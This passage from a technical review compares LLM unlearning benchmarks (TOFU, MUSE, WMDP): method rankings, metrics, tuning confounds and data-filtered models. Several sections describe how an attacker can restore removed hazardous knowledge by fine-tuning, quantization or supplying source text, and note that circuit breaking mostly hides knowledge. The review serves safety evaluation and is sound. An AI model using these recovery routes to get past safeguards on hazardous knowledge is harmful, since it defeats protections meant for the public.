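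- the comparison with a retrained model, where one exists, including membership inference
- forget questions in wordings and formats that played no part in tuning
- retained questions on neighboring subjects that the developer hasn't seen
- relearning and quantization, which Dorna and colleagues recommend for the last audit before release because they need access to the weights and extra computing time

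If the developer changes the settings after seeing these results, the results become tuning scores too, and the next test needs new questions. WMDP's questions are all public, so someone has to write new ones for it.

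## Whether a score on one benchmark predicts another

A developer who wants to remove hazardous knowledge will find more published results on TOFU than on WMDP, so it would save work if TOFU scores predicted WMDP scores. "Predict" can mean several things. It can mean that a method that ranks high on TOFU also ranks high on WMDP, even though researchers apply it to a different model for each benchmark. It can also mean that two metrics give similar results for the same unlearned model, or that a single model that has to forget both private records and virology passes the tests for both.

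Published results mostly cover how unlearning methods rank and whether metrics agree. Tests on the usual target models can't show whether one model would pass both kinds of test, because those models haven't learned both kinds of content. For example, Zephyr-7B was never trained on TOFU's invented authors, so it has no knowledge of them to remove. The correlations below were recalculated from the papers' tables.

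### Seven methods on TOFU and WMDP

*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* compares the same seven methods on both benchmarks. They include WGA, a form of gradient ascent that gives less weight to tokens to which the model already assigns low probability, and two methods the paper introduces, BS-T and BS-S. BS-T also lowers the probability of the other tokens to which the model assigns high probability at each point. BS-S adds whole answers generated by the model to the forget set.

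The paper's combined TOFU score is the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility, and doesn't include privacy. The paper has no combined score for WMDP, so the table uses a similar one. Forgetting is how far accuracy has moved from the original toward 25%, the level of random guessing, averaged over biology and cybersecurity. Utility is the share of the original model's lead over guessing on MMLU that remains. With NPO, biology accuracy fell from 64% to 27%, which is 37 of the possible 39 points, and cybersecurity accuracy fell from 45% to 30%, or 15 of 20, so forgetting is 0.85. MMLU accuracy fell from 58% to 44%, which leaves 19 of 33 points, so utility is 0.58. The harmonic mean is 0.69.

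The TOFU scores are for Llama-3.1-8B, the model closest in size to Zephyr-7B, on the 10% split. Tied methods each get the average of their ranks, and d is the difference between a method's two ranks.

| Method | TOFU: combined | TOFU: rank | WMDP: biology / cyber / MMLU | WMDP: combined | WMDP: rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BS-S | 0.64 | 1 | 26 / 27 / 54 | 0.91 | 1 | 0 |
| BS-T | 0.63 | 2.5 | 26 / 28 / 52 | 0.86 | 3 | 0.25 |
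| NPO | 0.63 | 2.5 | 27 / 30 / 44 | 0.69 | 5 | 6.25 |
| RMU | 0.62 | 4 | 29 / 27 / 55 | 0.90 | 2 | 4 |
| WGA | 0.52 | 5 | 27 / 30 / 48 | 0.77 | 4 | 1 |
| Gradient difference | 0.50 | 6 | 27 / 28 / 43 | 0.68 | 6.5 | 0.25 |
| SimNPO | 0.29 | 7 | 27 / 31 / 44 | 0.68 | 6.5 | 0.25 |

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n methods,

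ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n · (n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 · 12 / (7 · 48) = 0.79.

Correcting for ties lowers the rank correlation ρ to 0.78. This looks strong, but it is based on only seven methods. A rough 95% confidence interval comes from converting ρ to z = ½ · ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of methods. With z at 1.05 and a standard error of 0.5, the interval for ρ runs from about 0.07 to 0.97, or from almost no correlation to an almost perfect one.

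BS-T and BS-S also raise the correlation because they do well on both benchmarks, and their developers had a strong incentive to keep improving them until they did. For the other five methods, ρ is 0.67, with an interval from about −0.5 to 0.98. With so few methods, the correlation would be statistically significant only if both benchmarks ranked them identically.

The correlation also depends on which TOFU experiment is used. The paper has nine, covering three forget-set sizes on each of three models. Their correlations with the WMDP ranking range from 0.41 to 0.96 when all seven methods are included, and from −0.15 to 0.92 without BS-T and BS-S. The nine correlations aren't independent, because they all use the same WMDP ranking.

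Even within TOFU, the ranking of methods on one model doesn't always predict the ranking on another. When 10% of the data is to be forgotten, the seven methods rank in the same order on the 3B and 8B models. At 1%, the correlation between the two rankings is only 0.36, mainly because RMU ranks last on the 3B model and second on the 8B model. A change in ranking between TOFU and WMDP may therefore have little to do with the difference in their content.

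The two rankings also depend on different things. Every method in the table reduced the WMDP biology score to between 26% and 29%, so the methods differ on WMDP mostly in how much MMLU accuracy they keep. On TOFU, forgetting varies much more, from 0.18 for SimNPO to 0.58 for BS-S, while six of the seven methods have a utility between 0.70 and 0.72. The correlation of 0.78 therefore mostly relates forgetting on TOFU to the MMLU accuracy kept after unlearning on WMDP. It's plausible that methods that balance forgetting and utility better would do well on both benchmarks, but that is a weaker claim than saying that forgetting on TOFU predicts forgetting on WMDP.

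SimNPO's results on TOFU did not predict its results on WMDP. On TOFU, it removed little of the targeted knowledge and left the 8B model's utility almost unchanged, at 0.72 compared with 0.73 before. On WMDP, it removed nearly all the measured biology knowledge and lowered the model's MMLU score by 14 points.

### Four methods on TOFU and MUSE

TOFU and MUSE are more alike, since both train a model on the content to be removed and supply another model trained without it. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SimNPO, tested four methods on both benchmarks. The table shows the results for TOFU's 5% split and MUSE's news articles.

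| Model | TOFU: forget quality | TOFU: utility | News: VerbMem | News: KnowMem | News: PrivLeak | News: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 1.00 | 0.62 | 20.8 | 33.3 | 0 | 53.8 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 2.3 | 44.8 | 72.9 | 39.7 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 2.5 | 56.9 | 108.9 | 37.6 |
| Gradient difference | below 10⁻⁸ | 0.56 | 4.9 | 31.3 | 108.1 | 28.2 |
| Gradient ascent | below 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20.1 | 0 |

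SimNPO and NPO easily pass TOFU's test for deletion, but both fall far outside the PrivLeak range of −5 to +5 that MUSE accepts. Nearly perfect forget quality on TOFU thus coincided with severe over-forgetting on MUSE, even though both scores use a retrained model as the reference.

The rankings for forgetting don't match either. Gradient difference and gradient ascent both fail TOFU's test so badly that it is reasonable to treat them as tied. Forget quality then has a correlation of −0.21 with PrivLeak's distance from zero. Its correlation with KnowMem is −0.74 if the lowest KnowMem score is best, and 0.11 if the score closest to the retrained model's is best. The −0.74 comes mostly from gradient ascent, whose ruined model gets a perfect KnowMem score of zero. Four methods are too few for a usable estimate of any of these correlations, but the KnowMem results show that the scoring rule can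 reverse the sign.

The ranking of methods by utility is more consistent. SimNPO kept the most utility on TOFU, the news articles and the Harry Potter books, followed each time by NPO, gradient difference and gradient ascent. A random ranking of four methods would match a given order only once in 24 times. However, the top three methods on TOFU are separated by steps of only 0.01, so part of this agreement may be luck.

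The size of SimNPO's utility loss on TOFU did not predict its loss on the news articles. It lost about 6% on TOFU and 27% on the news articles. Much of this gap arises because TOFU's Model Utility combines scores on retained invented authors, real authors and world facts. On the retained invented authors alone, word overlap with the right answers fell from 0.98 to 0.54, a loss of 45%. The combined score stayed high because scores on real authors and world facts stayed about the same or rose. Comparisons of utility across benchmarks should therefore use questions at a similar distance from the forget set.

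### Why the same method ranks first in one paper and last in another

The ranking of SimNPO and NPO depends more on the paper than on the benchmark. In *Simplicity Prevails*, SimNPO beats NPO on every TOFU and news score in the table, assuming lower is better for VerbMem and KnowMem. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, NPO beats SimNPO in all nine TOFU experiments.

The scoring rules explain part of the reversal. The later paper leaves out privacy, and SimNPO also dropped from first to sixth in Dorna and colleagues' TOFU ranking when privacy was left out. But the rules can't explain all of it, because SimNPO also forgot too little by the deletion standard. On the 10% split with the 8B model, it scores only 0.18 for forgetting, while the retrained model scores 0.57.

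Tuning probably accounts for much of the rest. Fan and colleagues searched only small values of SimNPO's retain weight, from 0.05 to 0.25. This weight sets how heavily preservation counts. The later paper lists no search over it for SimNPO. The settings it lists also give 25 combinations for each of its own methods, 20 for SimNPO, 12 for NPO and 7 for gradient difference.

*Simplicity Prevails* tuned its methods unevenly across benchmarks. On TOFU and WMDP, Fan and colleagues tuned both SimNPO and NPO, but on MUSE they tuned only SimNPO and took the other methods' settings from the benchmark's developers. Their NPO code also differed between benchmarks. They followed the original NPO study on TOFU and the benchmark's version on MUSE, and adapted the TOFU code for WMDP. They included RMU only in the WMDP comparison, so their results can't show how its rank would change on TOFU or MUSE.

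*Forget What Comes Next* handles tuning much better. It compares seven methods in eight settings: three sizes of TOFU, both MUSE collections, WMDP biology, WMDP cybersecurity and a test with planted noise. The study covered about 2,400 configurations and took roughly 2,000 GPU hours. Within each benchmark, every method used the same model, data, optimizer and training length.

The paper summarizes all of a method's settings instead of picking one. For each level of forgetting, it takes the best utility among settings that forget at least that much, and then computes the area under the resulting curve. Suppose one setting gets halfway to the forgetting target and keeps 90% of the original utility, while another reaches the target and keeps 60%. The area is 0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.75. A method that reaches the target with no loss of utility scores 1.

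PINT, the paper's own method, makes the model's internal state less informative about the next token of a forget text. Its average area is 0.95, and no other method averages above 0.90. In six of the eight settings, PINT is the best or within 1% of the best. These results are the strongest evidence that one method can do well on private facts, copyrighted text and hazardous knowledge, but they come from PINT's developers. The area measure also has a weakness, because a method that keeps all its utility but never gets more than halfway to the target still scores 0.5, even though no setting would pass.

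In the original MUSE results, and again in *Simplicity Prevails*, gradient ascent wiped out everything the model knew about the retained news articles. With a learning rate chosen by the same search, it brought word-for-word recall down to the retrained model's level and kept 83% of the original utility. The earlier failures were therefore partly a result of the settings.

### What else differs between the benchmarks

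Even when methods are tuned equally, several other differences could change their ranking. *Forget What Comes Next* uses a 1B Llama model for TOFU, 7B models for MUSE and WMDP, and a 2.7B model for the planted noise. On WMDP, PINT and RMU change only part of three layers, while the other methods change the whole model. A difference in ranking between TOFU and WMDP could therefore come from the model's size or from which part of it each method changes.

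How well the model knew the material also matters. Fan and colleagues tested this by splitting TOFU's 5% forget set in two and training Llama-2-7B on only one half, along with the retained authors. They then unlearned both halves. NPO's forget quality was 0.47 on the half the model had never seen and 0.00 on the half it had memorized. SimNPO scored 0.70 on both. Both halves contained the same kind of questions about the same kind of invented authors, so memorization alone was enough to change NPO's result from a pass to a failure.

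Memorization varies even more between benchmarks. Before unlearning, MUSE's books model continues passages from the novels almost perfectly, whereas Zephyr, which learned virology from scattered texts, gets about a third of the biology questions wrong. This is one reason to expect different results for injected knowledge and knowledge from pretraining. Another is that in Deeb and Roger's experiments, two of three methods removed injected birthdays far more thoroughly than facts learned in pretraining.

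Text length may also favor some methods. On TOFU, NPO's forget quality was 0.58 on the half of the questions with shorter answers and 0.81 on the other half. SimNPO corrects for length, so it could have an advantage on short answers that shrinks on long passages. TOFU's answers are about a sentence long, while the training chunks in *Forget What Comes Next* have 2,048 tokens for MUSE and 512 for WMDP.

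Training on the retain set can raise a method's utility on TOFU because 400 of the 617 questions in TOFU's utility test come from that set. In *Forget What Comes Next*, NPO and UNDIAL ended up above the original model's utility because they had trained on those answers. The retain texts for WMDP are papers and code, which don't prepare a model for MMLU as directly. This could help explain why NPO lost so little utility on TOFU in the seven-method comparison but lost 14 points on MMLU.

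### When metrics disagree about the same model

If two metrics disagree about one model, a ranking based on one can't be expected to transfer to a benchmark that uses the other. *Forget What Comes Next* shows such a disagreement in its results on the news articles. Each of the seven methods lost at least a third of the original utility before the model's answers about the forgotten articles were as poor as the retrained model's, as measured by KnowMem. The same runs look much better when measured by VerbMem. PINT matched the retrained model and kept 91% of the utility, compared with 83% for gradient ascent and 68% for RMU. The models, data and training runs are identical, so the difference must come from the metric.

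This makes "does well on MUSE" ambiguous. A publisher worried about copied passages could accept PINT's result, but someone who wants an article's facts removed would have to accept a much larger loss, even with the best method.

Metrics disagree in a similar way on TOFU. *Simplicity Prevails* reports a forget quality of 0.99 for SimNPO, which suggests a model almost identical to the retrained one. But the SimNPO model seems to give the correct answers a probability of only 0.03, compared with about 0.15 for the retrained model. The table labels these columns as one minus the probability, but the values for the unlearned models, such as 0.00 for gradient ascent, only make sense as the probabilities themselves. Forget quality is based on the truth ratio, which compares right and wrong answers, so it can stay in the normal range when both become less likely. PrivLeak uses the probability of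 the text itself, which may be why SimNPO does so much worse on it.

*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* describes the opposite disagreement, in which the scores indicate forgetting but the model still answers correctly. When asked in which language the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes, a model unlearned with NPO correctly answered, "She mainly writes in English." Yet the probability of the trained answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06, and the word overlap from 1.00 to 0.20. The paper argues that this happens because probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering the probability of one answer raises the probability of others, which tend to be paraphrases.

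The example is weak evidence, since a model that has never heard of the author might also guess English. The systematic comparison is stronger evidence. A language model judged how close the answers were in meaning to the original ones, and NPO's answers were considerably closer than the retrained model's. A low word-overlap score on TOFU is therefore a poor predictor of an entailment score, and an even poorer predictor of results on a hazardous-knowledge test.

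### Two tests that expose hidden differences

A method can also do well on the standard benchmarks and fail when the facts to forget and the facts to keep are very close together. *Forget What Comes Next* tests this with bioS, in which a 1B Llama model first learns the occupations and university majors of 1,024 invented people. Each combination of the eight occupations and eight majors is equally common, so neither gives a clue to the other. The model must then forget the occupations of 256 of these people but keep their majors.

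RMU and PINT both brought accuracy on the occupations close to the 12.5% expected from guessing. Accuracy on the majors was still 97% with PINT but fell from 99% to 19% with RMU, and tuning RMU's layers and other settings didn't bring it up to PINT's level. RMU had kept more MMLU accuracy than any other method in the seven-method comparison on WMDP, so its WMDP result would not have predicted this drop.

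The planted-noise test checks for deletion of individual training examples. Earlier researchers had added a random vector ξ to the input of certain texts while pretraining a 2.7B model. A model that has trained on such a text reacts to it in a direction that matches the noise. Let ∇ be the gradient, which shows how the model's loss on the text would change with its input, and let ε be the scale of the noise. The match is

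I = −(∇ · ξ) / (ε · ‖∇‖).

If the model has never met the noise, I follows a standard normal distribution. Training on the noise tends to make it positive. The unlearning task covers 48 of these texts, and the score is

detectability = (2/48) · ΣΦ(I) − 1,

where Φ(I) is the share of a standard normal distribution below I. On average, Φ(I) is 0.5 for unfamiliar noise, which gives a detectability of 0. If it averages 0.8, detectability is 0.6. The target is therefore known in advance, and a tester can check deletion from pretraining without a retrained model.

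PINT made the noise undetectable and kept 91% of the original utility, measured by how well the model predicts ordinary text. The best of the other six methods kept 63%. This was the largest gap in the comparison, so the other methods' results on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP predicted their results on this test poorly. Chance plays some part, because with 48 texts a model that had never seen the noise would typically score between about −0.16 and 0.16. The researchers also evaluated many checkpoints of each run, which makes it easier to find one that scores near zero, but every method had the same number of runs.

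### What carries over, and how to test the rest

Results transfer best when the test setup changes little. Scores on WMDP's public biology questions predicted scores on the withheld ones fairly well, and six methods ranked the same on TOFU whether testers sampled answers or used greedy decoding. PINT's result on WMDP's cyber questions also held on Llama-3-70B, a model ten times as large. Accuracy on those questions fell from 53.0% to 27.6%, while MMLU accuracy fell by only 0.2 points.

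A method's typical side effects may transfer between benchmarks better than its scores do. RMU nearly wiped out Zephyr's ability to answer MMLU's virology questions, and it did the same to knowledge of the facts closest to the forget set in SUITE and of people's majors in bioS. The three tests used different models and content. Two came from developers of competing methods, but RMU's own developers reported the virology result. On a new subject, RMU will probably also damage knowledge close to the forget set.

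The seven-method comparison of overall rankings gives a modest reason to try a method on WMDP if it did well on TOFU, but no reason to skip the WMDP test. The evidence is even weaker that a particular score, a pass on a deletion test, or robustness carries over from one benchmark to another. For example, four-bit quantization restored Harry Potter content that NPO had removed, but did not change NPO's WMDP score.

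A better experiment would separate the effect of the kind of content from the effect of how the model learned it. Researchers could write private facts, story passages and harmless technical facts that stand in for hazardous ones, all of similar length and repeated a similar number of times. They would train one copy of a model on this material during pretraining and another during fine-tuning. They would give each unlearning method the same number of tuning runs and score all three kinds of content with the same metrics, alongside the usual ones from TOFU, MUSE and WMDP.

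The number of methods has to be much larger. If the true correlation between scores on two benchmarks is 0.8, it takes about 27 methods to get a 95% confidence interval that stays above 0.6. Ten versions of NPO wouldn't count as ten methods, because they are likely to succeed and fail together.

The researchers would also need to repeat each test with new facts of the same kind. If rankings on two sets of private facts correlate at only 0.7, nobody should expect a higher correlation between private facts and virology. With r₁ and r₂ as the correlations between repeated tests on each benchmark, a standard estimate of the underlying relationship is

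corrected ρ ≈ observed ρ / √(r₁ · r₂).

If scores on a privacy benchmark and a hazardous knowledge benchmark have an observed correlation of 0.70, and repeats of each benchmark correlate at 0.9 and 0.8, correcting for noise raises the correlation between the two benchmarks to 0.82. Without the repeats, noise in the rankings would look like a difference between privacy and hazardous knowledge.

Testing whether one model can pass both kinds of test would require using each method to remove all the content targeted by both tests from a single model. The SemEval competition did something similar with invented stories and biographies, but not with hazardous knowledge. It would then be useful to compare the share of models that pass both tests with the share expected if the results were unrelated. For example, if 60% passed the privacy test and 50% passed the hazard test, 30% would be expected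 to pass both by chance. A figure near 50% would mean that almost every model that passed the hazard test also passed the privacy test.

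## Which compliance metrics safety evaluators use

Researchers rarely score privacy and hazard benchmarks with the same metrics, which makes the benchmarks harder to compare. Some have also used the entailment score and the quantization test on WMDP, while others have argued that word overlap and cosine similarity don't suit it. WMDP's usual scores leave out several other metrics, such as extraction strength, perhaps only because nobody has tried them.

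In the table, a dash marks a metric that is missing for no stated reason.

| Metric | Origin | Use on hazardous knowledge | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a retrained model | TOFU and MUSE | Missing by design | Yoon and colleagues: WMDP's target matches no definite part of the training data |
| Forget quality | TOFU | Missing | It needs a retrained model |
| Membership inference | MUSE and RWKU | Missing from WMDP's scores | – |
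| Word overlap | TOFU and MUSE | Rejected for written answers | Reisizadeh and colleagues: the answers are open-ended, specialized and involve reasoning |
| Cosine similarity | General unlearning research | Rejected for written answers | The same |
| Entailment score | Work on TOFU | Adopted in one study, rejected in another | Fan and colleagues: choosing an option doesn't show what the model writes. Reisizadeh and colleagues: the same objection as to word overlap |
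| Extraction strength | Research on memorization, then TOFU and MUSE | Missing | – |
| Quantization test | MUSE | Adopted | Fan and colleagues: it changes the weights without adding knowledge |

Habit explains part of this pattern. Fan and colleagues list how earlier work tested each of the 12 methods they compare. Researchers had measured forgetting on WMDP for seven of the methods, always with multiple-choice questions. They had used written answers for seven methods, but only on TOFU, MUSE or a dataset of harmful content. Three methods, including SimNPO, are in both groups, so even researchers who used both kinds of benchmark kept to the format that came with each.

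### How the aims differ

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that most unlearning research has dealt with privacy and data removal. A privacy metric can assess each record separately, because every leaked birth date is a failure in itself. Hazardous knowledge is harder to assess item by item. Barez and colleagues point out that the same information can be both beneficial and harmful, and that a model may combine seemingly harmless pieces for a harmful purpose.

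An average over questions can hide large differences in how dangerous unlearned models are. Suppose a test asks about the steps of various attacks. A model that correctly answers half the questions about every attack can get the same score as one that correctly answers every question about half the attacks, though the second is much more dangerous. Compliance metrics and WMDP accuracy both have this weakness.

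Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, argue that how deeply a model must forget depends on the attacker. For copyrighted text, they think it is usually enough to stop the model from outputting it, so copyright tests tend to use word overlap and exact matches. For personal data, they expect attackers to use membership inference and relearning, so the model's internal traces of the data must also fade. For hazardous knowledge, they require "true forgetting", meaning equivalence to a model retrained without the forget set, because a determined attacker with access to the weights can recover whatever the model only suppresses. They find that none of the methods they review achieves true forgetting.

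Ranking the threats by the attacker's access makes sense, but the definition of true forgetting doesn't suit hazardous knowledge, because a model retrained without the targeted data may still learn the knowledge from other sources. The scheme also applies the weaker requirement to personal data, even though the law may require its deletion. Evaluators need evidence that hazardous knowledge is absent and stays absent when someone tampers with the model.

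### Scoring written answers

Reisizadeh and colleagues give the most detailed reasons for preferring one score to another. Their metric, leak@k, measures the most revealing of several sampled answers. It works with any underlying score, so they had to choose one for each benchmark.

On TOFU, safety evaluators use entailment and a language model as judge. TOFU's reference answers are full sentences in which only a few words are secret, so an answer can match most of the words and still get the secret wrong. On MUSE's news articles, they use word overlap because the reference answers are short key phrases. Entailment would be too coarse here because it scores each answer 0 or 1, with no partial credit for half a phrase. On WMDP, they use multiple-choice accuracy and a judge that rates each written answer from 1 to 3 by how much it reveals.

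There is a strong case against using word overlap on WMDP. The earlier baking question was about what makes a sourdough loaf rise, and the reference answer was "wild yeast". The reply "Microbes on the grain ferment the dough, and their gas lifts it" is essentially right but shares no words with the reference. "Wild yeast plays no part in it" is wrong but contains both words. A score based on the fraction of reference words that appear in the reply would give the first reply 0 and the second 1.

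Cosine similarity tries to compare meaning instead of wording. A separate model turns each text into a list of numbers, a and b, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ · ‖b‖)

A cosine similarity of 1 means that the lists of numbers representing two texts point in the same direction. But "The key is under the third stair" and "The key is under the fourth stair" are likely to get a high score, although they give different locations for the key. Reisizadeh and colleagues avoid cosine similarity on all three benchmarks. On MUSE, they avoid it because a long reply can look similar to a short reference even when the key words are missing. This objection applies to the metric in general, so it doesn't show that safety work has special needs.

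Their objection to entailment on WMDP is harder to assess, because entailment is supposed to ignore wording. An entailment model should label "Wild yeast plays no part in it" as a contradiction of the reference, but it might label the reply about microbes as neutral if it lacks the baking knowledge to connect microbes with yeast. In virology, the equivalent connection may require expert knowledge that a small entailment model lacks. The objection has some merit, but less than the one against word overlap.

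Fan and colleagues nevertheless use entailment for WMDP's biology questions. The two papers share two authors, Soumyadeep Pal and Sijia Liu, so they don't come from rival groups. The form of the test probably explains most of the disagreement. Fan and colleagues put the answer options in the prompt, so a good reply is nearly identical to one of them and easy to compare with the reference. Reisizadeh and colleagues leave the options out, so the model explains things in its own words. Entailment seems reasonable for the first kind of reply, and a judge that can follow an explanation seems reasonable for the second. To check this, a tester could ask biologists to label a few hundred replies of each kind and see which score agrees with their labels more often.

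Dorna and colleagues found extraction strength the most reliable of 12 metrics on TOFU. They list it as an addition to TOFU and MUSE but not to WMDP, and don't give a reason for the omission. It would be awkward on WMDP because many answers are short. If "wild yeast" counts as two tokens, for example, the only possible scores are 0, 0.5 and 1. A tester could calculate it on the forget texts instead, but that would measure whether the model can recite scientific papers, which an attacker can read without a model.

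### Membership inference without a list of members

To adapt PrivLeak to TOFU, Dorna and colleagues needed texts that resembled the forget set but that no model had trained on. They produced them by repeating TOFU's procedure with the same version of GPT-4 and the same prompts, which was possible because the authors it describes are invented. A tester working with real virology papers might have to compare them with papers published after the model's training ended, and an attack could then succeed simply by detecting newer topics and terminology.

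Off-the-shelf models such as Zephyr are also difficult to evaluate because outsiders don't know which papers were in their training data. RWKU runs membership inference on these models anyway, but without a retrained model as a reference. Its scores can therefore show that unlearning changed how well the model predicts a text, but not how well it should predict that text afterwards.

Even if these problems were solved, membership inference would not match the safety aim, because someone planning an attack wants answers and doesn't care which paper the model learned them from. An unlearned model might show no sign of having read any of the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set and still answer the benchmark's questions from textbooks. It might also fail to answer them but assign suspiciously low probabilities to the papers, which would suggest it had been trained on them. Membership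 inference would be useful to a developer who had promised to delete a particular collection, such as a licensed database of virus research, because that promise is about data.

### Models that never saw the hazardous texts

WMDP has no retrained model because its developers chose not to define the unlearning target as a set of documents. Li and colleagues contrast WMDP with benchmarks that remove specific samples or artificially chosen sets, and they list TOFU as one that uses artificially chosen sets.

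*Deep Ignorance*, by researchers at the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, comes close to supplying the missing model. Its main question was whether filtering dangerous biology out of the pretraining data makes a model with public weights harder to misuse. To find out, the researchers trained models from scratch with and without the filtered documents:

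1. A language model extracted key terms from WMDP's biology forget texts.
2. The filter flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms.
3. The strong version removed every flagged document. This took out 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage, which included more specialized material.
4. The weak version did the same in the main stage. In the final stage, a classifier gave the flagged documents a second look, and only 4.96% of the documents in that stage were lost.
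5. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered and unfiltered data, for 550 billion tokens each.

Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training. Training a second model takes far more, so nobody trains one just to check an unlearning method. However, the researchers published their models and offer them as a test-bed for unlearning. A tester can apply a method to the unfiltered model, using the flagged documents as the forget set, and compare the result with the filtered model.

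#### What the filtered models reveal about WMDP

A model without biological knowledge can still score well on WMDP's biology questions by exploiting how they are written. Always choosing the longest option gives 46% accuracy. The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* reached only about 50%, because the researchers stopped training around that point to save computing power. On the full set, a model with considerable biological knowledge could therefore score about the same as one that always picks the longest option.

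The researchers therefore dropped the 405 of 1,273 questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868. A model that got those 405 right and guessed on the rest would score (405 + 217) / 1,273, or about 49%. That is probably too high for a model without the hazardous knowledge, because the three language models may have used real biology to recognize a plausible option. Still, it casts further doubt on 25% as the expected score for a model that never saw the forget texts. After RMU, Zephyr scored 31.2%, well below the score from the length rule.

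A second version of the test has 1,076 questions and shows the model no list of options. The tester measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately and corrects for length. On this version, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. On the 868 multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, the RMU variant earlier called RR.

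Circuit breaking would rank first on the multiple-choice questions under WMDP's usual rule. But if the filtered model is the standard, circuit breaking scored too low, much as methods on MUSE can score below the retrained model on VerbMem. This may be because the filtered model still uses clues in the options, while circuit breaking disrupts how the model handles anything that resembles the subject.

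The second version of the test also produces almost everything needed for a truth ratio. Its length-corrected probabilities for right and wrong answers are the same kind of quantity TOFU uses, and the answers don't need paraphrasing because the models weren't fine-tuned on them. A tester could therefore calculate forget quality for WMDP's biology questions. With 1,076 questions, a model would fail at the 0.05 level if the gap between the two distributions exceeded about 0.06, compared with 0.095 for TOFU's largest forget set. A test this strict might reject a second filtered model that differed only in its random seed, so the tester would have to check for that first.

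#### A control for relearning

Relearning tests on pretrained knowledge usually lack a control model that was never trained on the facts. The filtered models can serve as this control for much of this biology. Suppose that, after the same further training, the original model scores 50%, the unlearned model 45% and the filtered model 35%. By the formula used earlier for TOFU, the unlearned model has recovered (45 − 35) / (50 − 35), or 67%, of the original model's lead over the filtered model. Without the control, a tester might attribute the whole 45% to incomplete unlearning.

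*Deep Ignorance* includes training runs of this kind, on WMDP's biology forget texts for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted far longer than the models with circuit breaking. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which teaches no hazardous biology, quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. This is good evidence that circuit breaking had mostly hidden the knowledge. Li and colleagues warned in 2024 that attackers could put filtered information back by fine-tuning. These results show that attackers can do so, but that it takes much more work than undoing circuit breaking.

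Another experiment shows why the control is necessary. The researchers used a language model to rewrite the forget texts with false information, then trained filtered models on the rewritten texts. The models' scores on hazardous biology often rose. False texts shouldn't teach correct answers, so the researchers suspect that the biological vocabulary helped the models exploit clues in the questions. The same improvement in an unlearned model would look like retained knowledge.

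#### Where the standard still falls short

The filter turns a vague subject into a definite list of documents, which the deletion standard requires. But the list depends on which terms the researchers search for and how many must appear. They chose to remove too much rather than too little, so the filter also removed a good deal of harmless text. An unlearning method that preserved the knowledge in that text would differ from the filtered model and lose points, even though it would have done what most developers want.

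The filtered models' training data also differed from the original in ways besides the missing documents. The filtered models went slightly more than once through their data to keep the amount of training equal. In the final stage, the weak version replaced removed documents with others that the classifier had approved, to keep the share of scientific text similar. These differences are probably small compared with the effect of the filter, but TOFU's retrained model has no such substitutions.

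The filter's search terms came from WMDP's own forget texts, so it suits the WMDP questions unusually well. This helps if the model serves as a standard on those questions. However, it makes the low scores weaker evidence that the model lacks knowledge of dangerous biology in general, since the filter may have missed hazardous texts that use other terms.

The claim that filtering did no visible damage to other knowledge also calls for caution, because the researchers didn't test virology. They checked 53 MMLU subjects outside biology, and school and college biology separately. They understandably left virology out of both groups because it overlaps with WMDP. But RMU did the most damage to virology, and testing a filtered model on it could show how much of that damage was necessary. Anyone can run this test on the published models.

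A model that lacks dangerous knowledge can still use it when someone supplies it. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on abstracts from the forget texts. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well, while models with circuit breaking did badly. The filtered models behave correctly by the deletion standard, because a model can understand a paper it never saw in training. But a developer worried about an agent that can search the web may prefer a model with circuit breaking, because it is worse at using dangerous text the agent finds. No defense the researchers tested held up when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

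These models can't serve as a standard for Zephyr or Llama, which learned from different data. According to *Deep Ignorance*, other openly published work on filtering at the time used models with under 2 billion parameters. Some developers of leading models had also mentioned filtering their data, but they didn't say precisely what they removed or how they judged the result, so an outsider can't build a comparison from their accounts.

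### From hazard benchmarks to TOFU

Methods and metrics have also moved from hazard benchmarks to compliance benchmarks. RMU began as a method for WMDP, and Dorna and colleagues included it in their TOFU comparison, where it came second despite a large loss of utility. A ranking limited to methods designed for privacy would have missed one of the strongest candidates. The comparison also revealed a loss of utility that WMDP's usual MMLU score tends to miss, because some of TOFU's utility questions are much closer to the forget set than MMLU's questions are.

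Dorna and colleagues also connected TOFU and MUSE to a standard library of general tests, including MMLU and GSM8K's arithmetic problems. The TOFU and MUSE developers now direct users to this toolkit for the maintained versions of their benchmarks, so the added tests should reach many of their users. Those users may not run them, though, and the toolkit's own TOFU ranking uses neither MMLU nor GSM8K.

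The general tests would be most useful for detecting damage that TOFU's short factual questions miss, such as a loss of arithmetic or reasoning. However, Fan and colleagues note that fine-tuning a model on a benchmark's data can weaken its general abilities before any unlearning takes place, which is one reason they prefer WMDP. A tester who runs MMLU on a TOFU model should therefore compare it with the fine-tuned original and the retrained model, not the base model.

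### WMDP as a measure of capability

Li and colleagues designed WMDP both to measure hazardous knowledge and to test methods for removing it. Most of the results above concern removal, but *Deep Ignorance* uses WMDP mainly to measure how much hazardous biology a model learned in training.

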